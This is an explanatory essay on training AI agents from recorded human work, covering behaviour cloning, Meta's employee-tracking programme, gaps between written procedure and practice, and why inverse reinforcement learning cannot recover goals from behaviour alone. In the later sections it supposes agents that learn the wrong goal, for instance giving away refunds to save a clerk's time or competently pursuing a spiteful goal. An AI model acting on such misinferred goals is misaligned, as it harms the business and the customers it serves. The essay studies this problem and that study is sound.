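# Training AI agents on recorded human work when the work is poorly documented

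## What it means to train an agent on recorded work

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in steps. It reads the screen, picks an action such as a click or a line of typing, and uses the result to pick the next action. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. This training gives the model plenty of general knowledge about office software but almost none about how a particular office works. *Work2Skill* (2026), a paper on teaching agents from screen recordings, uses the request "submit my reimbursement" as an example. An agent given only those words can't tell which internal portal to open, which receipts to attach or what to check before it sends the form. Staff know these things because they have done the task before, so some companies now record them at work to teach agents.

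An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. People have policies in this sense too. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of how machines learn by copying others, defines the policy of the "expert" being copied as a map from each state of the environment to a probability for every possible action. When a record of a person doing a task is used to teach an agent, the record is a *demonstration* and the person is the *demonstrator*.

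A raw demonstration is a *trace*, a time-ordered record of screenshots, clicks, keystrokes or log entries. The recording software in *Work2Skill* captures screen video, still images of key moments, and mouse and keyboard activity. Where an application supports it, the software also stores the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen, intended mainly for screen readers. The tree helps identify what was clicked, which the click's coordinates alone don't show. *Work2Skill* collected 350 demonstrations with this software, totaling about eight and a half hours. A typical demonstration lasts around a minute and a half and contains more than thirty actions.

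Most organisations also have a *written procedure*, often called a standard operating procedure, which sets out how staff should do the task. *Practice* is how staff actually do it, which can differ considerably from the procedure. A *specification* is whatever an agent's builders use to define its correct behaviour, whether a document, demonstrations, a score or some mixture. A team that trains an agent only on demonstrations makes practice the specification, whether or not it means to.

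### A returns desk

Take an invented shop whose clerks handle refund requests on a computer, often before the customer has sent anything back. The written procedure has two lines:

> Refund within 30 days with a receipt.
> Otherwise use judgement.

Three clerks work there, and they handle late returns differently. Clerk A refunds a late return if the item cost under $50. Clerk B first asks for the item back. Clerk C phones a supervisor, and the recording software does not capture the answer, so the trace shows a pause and then clerk C's next action. On 1 March the limit falls from $50 to $30. Nobody has to edit the written procedure, since it never contained a limit, but a $40 late refund that was fine in February is now wrong.

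Suppose a customer with a receipt asks for a refund on a $40 kettle 41 days after buying it. Clerk A refunds her, clerk B writes to ask her to send the kettle back, and clerk C makes a phone call. The recording software stores three different traces for the same request. None of the clerks broke the written procedure, because "use judgement" allows all three responses.

### Three routes from a recording to an agent

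The most direct use of a recording is to change the model itself. A neural network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. *Behaviour cloning* means adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the demonstrator's next action from what the recording contains up to that point. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as the foundational approach of the deep-learning era of imitation. In its standard form, training looks for the weights

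$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of recorded steps, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took at step $i$, and $h_i$ is everything the recording contains before that action. The term $\pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action. Training aims to find the weights that make the recorded actions, taken together, as probable as possible.

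The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the clerk paid the refund and the model had given that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds about −0.11 to the total. With a probability of 0.01, the step would add about −4.6.

This objective rewards the model for matching how often the clerks made each choice. Suppose ten recorded cases look identical to the model, and the clerks gave refunds in seven of them. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a refund, the total log probability of the clerks' choices is $7 \log p + 3 \log (1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.7$. The formula doesn't account for whether the seven refunds were sensible, or how the clerks' choices affected the customers or the shop's accounts.

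The formula also leaves out the demonstrator's doubt. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that imitation learning normally uses only the chosen action, as a "hard label", and not the probability the expert would have given each option, so a clerk who agonised over the kettle supplies the same label as one who gave it no thought.

The survey's definition assumes that demonstrators are "proficient", which may not be true in offices. The survey says that an agent that copies an expert is not generally meant to outdo the expert, although it covers some methods that try. It also warns that weaker demonstrators can put errors into the data, which the agent may then repeat. Recordings of ordinary work include whoever was working that day, so proficiency is not guaranteed.

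An agent can also use a recording as input, without any change to its weights. A language model picks each action based on its *context*, the text and images it has as input at that moment, and a developer can put a demonstration there as an example. Loading a long recording whole takes up a lot of the context, as *Work2Skill* notes, while a fixed selection of frames may omit a detail that turns out to matter.

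A *skill file* is more compact. It is a text of instructions, drawn from demonstrations or written by hand, that the agent reads before it acts. In the paper's experiments, one agent studied each recording and wrote a skill file, which the researchers added to the standing instructions of the agent that did the task. They tested four models on two sets of computer tasks. The models' mean scores, out of 100, were 4.7 to 10.5 points higher with a file than without one on one set, and 3.1 to 7.5 points higher on the other.

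That is a real gain, but the conditions were favorable. In this comparison, the agents attempted the same tasks that people had demonstrated, and each task had an official check of success. The researchers had also discarded recordings that missed a key operation or ended in the wrong state. The returns desk has no such filter, and for late returns it isn't obvious what one would test.

The practice has spread beyond research groups. *Work2Skill* names OpenAI's Record & Replay and the Record a skill feature in Anthropic's Claude assistant as tools that bring it to ordinary users.

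Someone can also turn the recording into fixed program rules, which run the same way every time. A recorded spreadsheet macro is a simple version of this. More careful versions replace the particular values in the recording with blanks, so that the script works for a new customer and a new amount. Clerk A's rules would be to refund if the request comes within 30 days and there is a receipt, and otherwise to refund if the price is under $50. Clerk C's work is harder to turn into rules because the programmer has no record of what the supervisor answered, and can do little more than write "phone the supervisor" as a rule.

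The same recording can be used for all three routes, but the choice affects how someone can correct the result. In a program, clerk A's limit is a number that a programmer can find and change. In a skill file, it is a phrase that a manager without technical training could edit, although the agent might still misread it. After behaviour cloning, the $50 limit is spread across many weights, with no single place to edit it. The usual remedy is to train again on different demonstrations or to add an instruction, which may not override the trained behaviour.

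### Meta records its own staff

Meta tried to collect such data from its own employees. In April 2026 it told them it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on work computers in the United States. According to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, the software would run on work-related apps and websites, log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots.

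According to an internal memo, Meta wanted the data because its models struggled with ordinary parts of computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Andy Stone, a spokesperson, said Meta would not use the data for performance assessments. In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a wider aim. He wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, and to notice where people had felt the need to intervene.

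Recordings suit the memo's purpose much better than Bosworth's. People hardly disagree about how to use a dropdown menu, and the next screenshot shows whether the right item is selected. A decision about a late return leaves the same sort of trace, but the clicks that pay out a refund look the same whether or not the refund was wise.

Employees objected from the start. When asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "There is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop," according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. More than 1,500 people had signed a petition by early June. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes the petition's warning about "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure".

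On 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's model-building unit, told staff in a memo that they could now pause the data collection for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). Pauses protect employees but leave gaps in the recording, and these gaps will not be random because people are most likely to pause when their work is sensitive.

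Geography also narrows the record. MCI covered only US-based employees, and Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that European law would likely prohibit this kind of monitoring. A multinational that records only where the law allows, but trains one agent for everyone, would teach it the habits of only some offices.

Part of what the petitioners feared then happened. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach*, Meta learned on 18 June that the collected data was open to staff across the company, and engineers released a fix within four hours, but it did not work. Drawing on internal documents, Paul and Singh reported in *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* that the exposed material included private conversations, performance data and the full text of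 prompts. Meta paused the programme on 22 June and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed anything. Kasriel said that Meta would switch MCI back on only once it was confident in its data protection, and that it had already "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool".

The programme was still suspended in mid-September. By then the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if MCI came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider. MCI is good evidence that a large company thought such data worth a serious dispute with its own staff. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the case provides no evidence about how well the resulting agents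 work.

### Document, practice, purpose and what the shop wants

When a customer comes to the returns desk on day 12 with a receipt, the written procedure calls for a refund, every clerk pays it, each clerk has an ordinary reason for doing so, and the shop is satisfied with the result. In cases like this, an agent would do the same thing whether it followed the procedure, the clerks' actions, their reasons or the shop's wishes, so it is easy to treat all four as one thing.

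In the case of the kettle on day 41, the document, the clerks' practice and the clerks' aims all differ. The document's only guidance is "use judgement", and the clerks handle the case in three different ways. The traces don't settle what the clerks are trying to achieve. Clerk A may want to keep the queue short, or may think that $40 is not worth an argument, and the clicks would be the same either way. Clerk B is probably worried about customers who keep both the goods and the money. Clerk C might want a better decision, or might just want somebody else to take the blame for a bad one.

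The shop may not want any of these things. It presumably wants customers to come back and few losses to fraud, and it may want people to get the same answer whoever is on duty, which no individual clerk can aim for. It may also not have decided what it wants. The finance manager and the head of customer service could easily disagree about the kettle, and the procedure may be only two lines long because they never had to settle the disagreement.

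Behaviour cloning trains the agent to copy what the clerks did, so it favours practice by construction. Checking how often the agent agrees with the clerks can't show whether that was a good choice, because the check also measures the agent against practice. For that the shop would need an *outcome measure*, a check of whether the result was good that doesn't depend on whether a person would have done the same. The shop could count, for instance, how many refunded items came back in a condition fit to sell, or how many customers with late returns bought something again within the year.

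## How written procedures differ from the work people do

The shop with the returns desk could write a longer procedure that sets a limit for late refunds, states who keeps the goods and lists the cases that go to a supervisor. The clerks would probably disagree less about the kettle, but their practice would still differ somewhat from the document. Hospitals and air forces have much longer manuals, and their staff still depart from them.

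Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which written procedures describe, from *work as done*. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) describes work as imagined as an idealised view of what should happen under normal conditions. Work as done is what actually happens as people adjust to changing conditions.

The three researchers argue that nobody can fully specify clinical work, even for common situations, because the system changes before anyone finishes describing it. They expect the adjustments people make to be much smaller in well-engineered settings such as manufacturing. Most offices contain both kinds of work. Refunding a purchase on day 12 with a receipt is close to production-line work, while handling a late return takes more adjustment.

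### What experts leave out

Written procedures differ from the work partly because people can't put everything they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick a face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. Knowledge that a person uses but can't readily state is called *tacit knowledge*. Office work involves similar knowledge. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching web agents by demonstration, points out that people have "muscle memory" for routine web tasks and find it tiring to describe them in detail.

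Because surgeons teach by explaining as they operate, researchers can count what their explanations leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior residents to perform a colonoscopy, an inspection of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory.

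The researchers then conducted a *cognitive task analysis*, a set of structured interviews meant to draw out the decisions behind a skilled performance. They used the answers to build a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points (14 in the main text, 16 in the abstract and appendix). Then they checked the film transcripts to see how many of these steps and decision points each surgeon had taught.

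| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even the most thorough surgeon left out more than half of the decisions. The omissions included some that a beginner would badly want to know about, such as how hard they can push without causing harm.

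The study is small, with three surgeons and one interviewer, and the checklist came from interviews with the same surgeons. If the surgeons could supply the missing items when asked the right question, then much of this knowledge wasn't tacit in Polanyi's strict sense. They had just left it out of their unprompted accounts, and procedures are usually based on accounts of that kind.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) repeated the exercise with a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. This time, three more surgeons helped build the reference list. The three surgeons who taught the procedure omitted an average of 51% of action steps and 73% of decision steps, and they explained how to do an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of all steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

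So questioning recovers a good deal, but a third of the steps on the list were still missing. Some of these may be truly tacit, and others may be other surgeons' habits, since a list pooled from several people can include steps that one of them never takes.

*Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* gives a general figure of about 30% for the share of automated decisions that clinical experts recall when they teach. The two surgical studies roughly agree, but groups of three are weak evidence for a general rate, and the figure shouldn't be applied to refund clerks.

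Some evidence suggests that the missing material matters. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn cricothyrotomy either from the usual materials or from materials based on such interviews. Surgeons who didn't know which group was which then watched them perform the procedure on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 out of 19 points and the other group 15.14, although their scores on a knowledge test didn't differ significantly.

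The comparison somewhat favors the new materials because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching. The two groups also had different instructors. Still, a fuller account of the task seems to have helped people do it.

Getting that account takes many hours. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis, and they report that trained analysts typically spend 30 to 35 hours per hour of expertise. A company would understandably rather install recording software, but a film alone would not have given these researchers their list of decisions.

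### Plans, stories and workarounds

Even if an expert could explain everything they know, people following the written procedure would still meet situations that nobody had thought of when writing it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made this argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), based on her research at Xerox. She held that people use a plan to orient themselves and work out the details once they can see the situation.

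Her main case was a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had written a plan for each copying job, and the system chose which instruction to display based on where the user appeared to be in that plan. The system could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as a button press. When users had misunderstood a step but pressed a button that fitted the plan, it displayed a next instruction that made no sense to them.

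Julian Orr, also at Xerox, studied the technicians who repaired the copiers. The company gave them a manual that led from symptoms to a diagnosis. In *Talking About Machines* (1996), Orr describes a machine whose error codes didn't match the real fault. The technician and a more senior specialist ran tests and swapped stories about earlier breakdowns until they had an explanation that fitted. Technicians later told each other such stories over meals, which spread much of the repair knowledge that wasn't in the manual.

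People also depart from written procedures when their tools work badly. A *workaround* is an improvised way of getting a job done despite a tool or rule that gets in the way, without fixing that tool or rule. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied hospitals where nurses had to scan a patient's wristband and then the drug, so that a computer could warn them if the two didn't match. Wristbands got soaked or chewed, scanner batteries ran down, and some drugs had no barcode. One workaround was to stick copies of patients' barcodes on carts and door frames and scan those instead.

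### Practical drift

Some departures from written procedure are deliberate, such as sticking a barcode to a door frame, but others develop without anyone deciding on them. The organisational theorist Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), called this *practical drift*, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A crew takes a shortcut, nothing bad happens and repetition makes the shortcut normal. Each group departs from the procedure in its own way while assuming that the other groups still follow it.

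Snook studied an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. Leveson, Allen and Storey describe in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* how far practice had moved from the written orders by then.

The orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered. Army helicopters flew to the town of Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for the journey in instead of switching to the one for the zone. The operation's commander testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.

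The fighter pilots' orders told them to change radio mode when they talked to certain aircraft without that equipment, but Black Hawks weren't on the list. Both practices made sense, given the helicopters' radios and the fighter pilots' list, but together they left the two groups unable to talk to each other.

Drift doesn't explain everything here. Someone with authority had approved the exception, and Leveson and colleagues put much of the blame on commanders who failed to coordinate the two services. What happened to the rules of engagement, the conditions a pilot must meet before firing, fits Snook's definition better. According to the accident report, briefings had simplified the rules, and some pilots no longer knew the details.

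### When people do only what is written

Taking away unwritten practice can show how much an organisation depends on it. Staff do this deliberately in a *work-to-rule*, a form of industrial action in which they follow the written rules exactly and do nothing beyond them. In 1968 the American air traffic controllers' union PATCO told its members to keep strictly to the official distances between aircraft. Long delays followed, although the controllers were doing what the rules required.

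Hollnagel and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what strict compliance with written policies would do to a hospital. If emergency doctors had to read and apply a guideline of fifty or more pages every time a patient came in with asthma, they would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have over 2,000 policies formally in force, and the researchers expect that enforcing all of them all the time would shut the system down.

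A work-to-rule probably exaggerates the gap between written procedures and actual work, since the people taking part want disruption and can choose the most awkward reading of each rule. *Robotic process automation*, in which a program carries out fixed rules on ordinary office applications, provides a test without that motive. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with leaders at two organisations that had tried it.

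A hospital spent about 18 months getting a program to handle two narrow billing tasks, and the program saved roughly a fifth of one full-time job. Updates to the hospital's records system and to insurers' websites kept breaking it. When a large company automated its invoice processing, its program was right 60% of the time at first and 95% after six months of repairs.

Wornow and colleagues blame the difficulty of turning tacit expertise into rules. That seems right but incomplete, since much of the trouble in the hospital came from changes to websites. The invoice project also let five people do work that had needed twenty, so written rules evidently covered a lot of that job. Both organisations still declined to extend the method to other work, and the invoice company needed two full-time employees to monitor the program because a single wrong invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

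### Replaying a log against the procedure

A company can see where its staff depart from the written procedure through *process mining*, the analysis of how work actually runs, using the records that business software keeps. The analysis starts from an *event log*, a table in which each row has a case number, an activity and a time. *Conformance checking* replays each case in the log against a formal model of the written procedure and counts the mismatches.

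Take the easy half of the returns desk, refunds within 30 days with a receipt, and suppose the shop expands that line into four steps: open the order (O), check the receipt (R), check the date (D) and pay the refund (P). A mismatch is either a required step missing from the log or a logged event that the procedure has no place for. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen (2012), in *Replaying History on Process Models*, look for the smallest number of mismatches that would explain each case. With every mismatch weighted equally, their fitness score comes to

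$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{mismatches}}{\text{events in the log} + \text{steps in the procedure}}$$

The denominator is the worst possible result, in which every logged event is out of place and every required step is missing. A score of 1 means a perfect match. In the five invented cases below, L stands for looking up whether the product is under a safety recall.

| Case | Log | Mismatches | Events + steps | Fitness |
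|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O R D P | 0 | 4 + 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | O D R P | 2 | 4 + 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | O R P | 1 | 3 + 4 | 0.86 |
| 4 | O R D L P | 1 | 5 + 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | O P | 2 | 2 + 4 | 0.67 |
| All | | 6 | 18 + 20 | 0.84 |

The score of 0.84 means that the shop's clerks mostly follow the four steps, but it's a poor guide to which departures matter. In case 2, the clerk checked the date before the receipt, which harms nobody, but the swap counts as one event out of place and one step missing. Case 3 scores better even though the clerk never checked whether the return was in time. Analysts can give some mismatches more weight than others, but then someone has to decide which steps matter, and the log doesn't show that.

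Case 4 loses points for a safety check that the shop would probably welcome. Case 5 has the lowest score and looks like carelessness or theft, but the clerk may have read the receipt and the date in the customer's email ten minutes earlier, in a program that doesn't write to this log.

The fitness score is useful only where the document is specific enough for a clerk to violate, so this method works even less well for late returns. Because "use judgement" rules nothing out, a faithful model of that line would give every late return a fitness of 1, whichever clerk handled it.

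### When the document is right

Hollnagel and colleagues hold that people's adjustments are the reason things go right, but that the same adjustments also lead to bad outcomes. Their view therefore gives no general reason to train an agent on what staff do rather than on what the manual says.

The 1994 shootdown shows how much harm the wrong choice can do. The officers who wrote the rules of engagement had deliberately made them slow to prevent this kind of accident. The rules required the lead fighter pilot to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer aboard the radar plane and wait for approval before firing. He did neither. Even the delays during the controllers' action in 1968 proved only that normal traffic depended on closer spacing than the rules allowed, not that the closer spacing was safe.

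When a patient's heart stops, a nurse may work around the barcode system by giving the drug at once and scanning it afterwards. A conformance check flags the case because the log has the events in the wrong order. Another workaround is to scan a copy of the patient's barcode from the side of a cart, then scan the drug and hand it over. That log has every step in the right order, but the scan doesn't confirm that the right patient is in front of the nurse.

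An agent built to follow the document would delay the drug in the emergency, and one trained on the ward's habits could learn to accept the copy on the cart. The wrong nurse would get the higher conformance score. To choose correctly in both cases, the agent's builders would have to know that the scan is meant to stop drugs reaching the wrong patient, and then find out how often drugs do reach the wrong patient when staff use the copies.

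## Why behaviour does not reveal the goal behind it

The builders of the hospital agent needed to know what the wristband scan was for. There is a well-developed argument that a program can't work out what nurses are trying to achieve just by watching recordings of them. A recording contains the action a person took but not the options they turned down. Many goals would lead to the same actions, and some of those goals have more to do with the person's own workload than with the job. People also make mistakes, and unless an observer knows what kind of mistakes they make, no number of recordings will show which actions reflect their goals and which are errors.

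### The options a trace leaves out

When clerk A refunds the $40 kettle, the trace records the refund but not the alternatives clerk A may have considered, such as store credit, a repair or a refusal. To infer a preference from the refund, an analyst has to supply the list of alternatives, and that list may be wrong. If the analyst assumes that the shop's software offers store credit when it doesn't, they will conclude that clerk A prefers cash refunds to store credit.

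In an essay on programs that infer people's goals, the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warn that if we wrongly believe someone could have taken an action, we may decide that they care a great deal about not taking it. Wrong beliefs about what the person knew have a similar effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a program that reads their keystrokes will infer that they like resetting them.

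Screen recordings are better than most data in this respect, because the software can store what was on the screen along with each click. But they may not show that a visible button needed a manager's permission, or that clerk A never noticed it.

### Many goals fit the same actions

In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a program starts with a *reward function*, a rule that gives points for each action in each situation, and learns a policy that collects as many points as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts instead with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it, so the reward function represents the person's goal.

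Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They had practical reasons for wanting the goal as well as the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes one of them, that a reward function is often a much more compact description of what someone is doing than a policy is.

Their paper describes all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be the best possible. For rewards that depend only on the situation, the condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives step by step, is

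$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the person takes in situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$. $V(s')$ is the total reward the person can expect from $s'$ onwards if they carry on as before. So a goal fits if each action the person took led, on average, to a situation at least as good as any other action would have.

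A reward that is zero everywhere satisfies that condition for any behaviour, because both sides are then zero. Every trace in the shop is therefore consistent with a clerk who has no preference between outcomes.

Researchers can exclude the zero reward by hand, but other ambiguities remain. Suppose a clerk earns 10 points for closing a refund case. The clerk would behave identically if 4 of those points came from opening the order and 6 from closing the case, with the 4 taken back from anyone who abandons an opened order. Every way of handling the case would still earn the same total. Researchers call this change to the reward *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when people choose with a certain kind of randomness, their behaviour narrows the possible rewards to those that differ only by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement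 Learning* (2026) has a similar result and adds that behaviour does not limit the rewards in situations the person never reaches.

Shaping alone does little harm while the work stays the same, because all the goals in the family lead to the same actions. Situations that never came up in the recordings are more worrying for a company that wants its agent to handle new cases.

### Speed or complaints?

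In February, when the limit was still $50, clerk A may have given refunds to finish cases quickly or to avoid complaints. Suppose that for an ordinary late return under the limit, a refund takes one minute and leads to a complaint 1% of the time. A refusal takes six minutes, because customers argue, and leads to a complaint 40% of the time. Either goal would then lead clerk A to give the refund.

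Any mixture of the two goals also favours the refund. If clerk A considers one complaint as bad as $\lambda$ minutes of work, a refund is as bad as $1 + 0.01\lambda$ minutes of work and a refusal is as bad as $6 + 0.40\lambda$, so the refund is better for every $\lambda \geq 0$. A company could therefore record a thousand of these cases without learning anything about $\lambda$.

Now a customer brings back a $40 kettle late, and the card she paid with has expired. Clerk A can still refund her, but only by filling in a bank transfer form that takes 20 minutes.

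| | Minutes | Chance of a complaint | Cost to clerk A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case, refund | 1 | 1% | $1 + 0.01\lambda$ |
| Ordinary case, refusal | 6 | 40% | $6 + 0.40\lambda$ |
| Expired card, refund | 20 | 1% | $20 + 0.01\lambda$ |
| Expired card, refusal | 6 | 40% | $6 + 0.40\lambda$ |

A clerk who cares only about speed will refuse, and one who cares only about complaints will fill in the form. A clerk who cares about both will find the two options equally good when $\lambda$, the number of minutes the clerk would spend to avoid one complaint, is $14/0.39$, or about 36. If clerk A fills in the form, clerk A's $\lambda$ is at least that high, and if clerk A refuses, it is at most that high.

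The best reply to the claim that many goals fit the same actions is to look at more varied cases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that recordings from sufficiently different environments can yield a goal that carries over to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains. But ordinary recordings contain only the cases that happened to come in, and a case like an expired card may turn up twice a year. The company would have to look for such cases or ask the clerk about hypothetical ones.

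Finding $\lambda$ would also reveal only what clerk A wants, which may have little to do with what the shop wants. Clerk A may hurry because four people are waiting or because a manager counts cases per hour. Clerk A may also dread complaints because they go on a personal record. The nurses who scanned copied barcodes were coping with poor tools. An agent may not share these constraints. If it can handle many requests at once, saving five minutes is worth almost nothing, but an agent that has learned to value clerk A's minutes would still give away kettles to save them.

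The 36-minute figure also depends on clerk A knowing how long the form takes. If clerk A thought it took five minutes, the refund would seem more attractive at every value of $\lambda$, and the analyst could infer nothing from the decision to fill in the form about how much clerk A minds complaints. The analyst would need to know about the mistake before drawing any conclusion from the click.

### When the person may be wrong

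*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a goal $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer $R$ from it. Different pairs of planner and goal can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers can have the same product.

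In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so further recordings would add nothing. He calls inferring the person's goals from this knowledge the "easy" version of the problem, and he considers it wide open even with unlimited computing power.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in this setting any goal fits any behaviour, because any goal can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always does what the person does.

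For less trivial examples, let $R$ give one point for doing what clerk A does and nothing for anything else. The table shows four planners given the request for a refund on the kettle.

| Planner | Goal | Points: refund | Points: ask for it back | Points: phone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: seeks the highest total in the long run | $R$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refund |
| Greedy: seeks the most points right now | $R$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refund |
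| Anti-rational: seeks the lowest total in the long run | $-R$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | Refund |
| Indifferent: does what clerk A does regardless | Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refund |

The greedy planner behaves like the rational one here because taking the available point at every step also gives the highest total. With most other goals, the two would act differently whenever waiting led to a higher total. Negating both the planner and the goal, however, leaves behaviour unchanged for any goal. A clerk who competently tries to please customers behaves exactly like one who tries to annoy them but always chooses the worst way to do it.

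Opposite goals can also lie behind the same action in more ordinary cases than that of the spiteful, hopeless clerk. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls when her opponent bets with great confidence. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his manner, that his hand is stronger.

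Observing someone in more varied situations doesn't necessarily reveal their goal if they can make mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he wrongly believes that he would relapse. The hypothesis that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but it may still be false.

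An agent that wrongly concluded that clerk A wanted to annoy customers, and then pursued that goal competently, would do the shop serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about *regret*, the gap between what a policy achieves for a goal and the best that any policy could achieve for it. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the largest possible for some goal it can't rule out. This is a worst case over every conceivable goal, most of them implausible, so it is a poor guide to how badly a real refund agent would do. But it means the recordings alone can't guarantee low regret.

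### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this principle doesn't favour the sensible explanation of the clerk's behaviour over the spiteful one when simplicity is measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing.

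A programmer can turn a program for "rational and wants $R$" into one for "anti-rational and wants $-R$" by adding two minus signs. The two programs are almost the same length, so a preference for short programs gives little reason to choose one over the other.

The explanation that a clerk wants nothing fits the clerk's behaviour at least as well as one that includes a goal. Any full description of a planner and a goal is enough to produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the goal. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into a fixed rule that the clerk always follows without wanting anything. The explanation without a goal is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation.

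Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it would need so much detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's goals and errors would have to get the size of every such effect right.

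This part of the case is weaker. If people's behaviour is complicated, the sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest one available. The reasoning also resembles a bad argument about physics. One can always write a "theory" that merely lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that physicists should stop preferring simple laws. However, the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

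In a note on a forum post by Armstrong about the result, an editor also cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques engineers use to keep their models simple. The editor still regards the proof as suggestive.

### How much has to be assumed

Commenters on the same post argued that a little common sense would be enough. One described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems to rule out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong goal is easy to exclude, but that a great many remain, and that someone who has excluded enough of them has more or less written the right goal by hand.

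In practice researchers make one large assumption about error in place of many small ones. A popular choice is that people pick better actions more often than worse ones, according to a fixed formula:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

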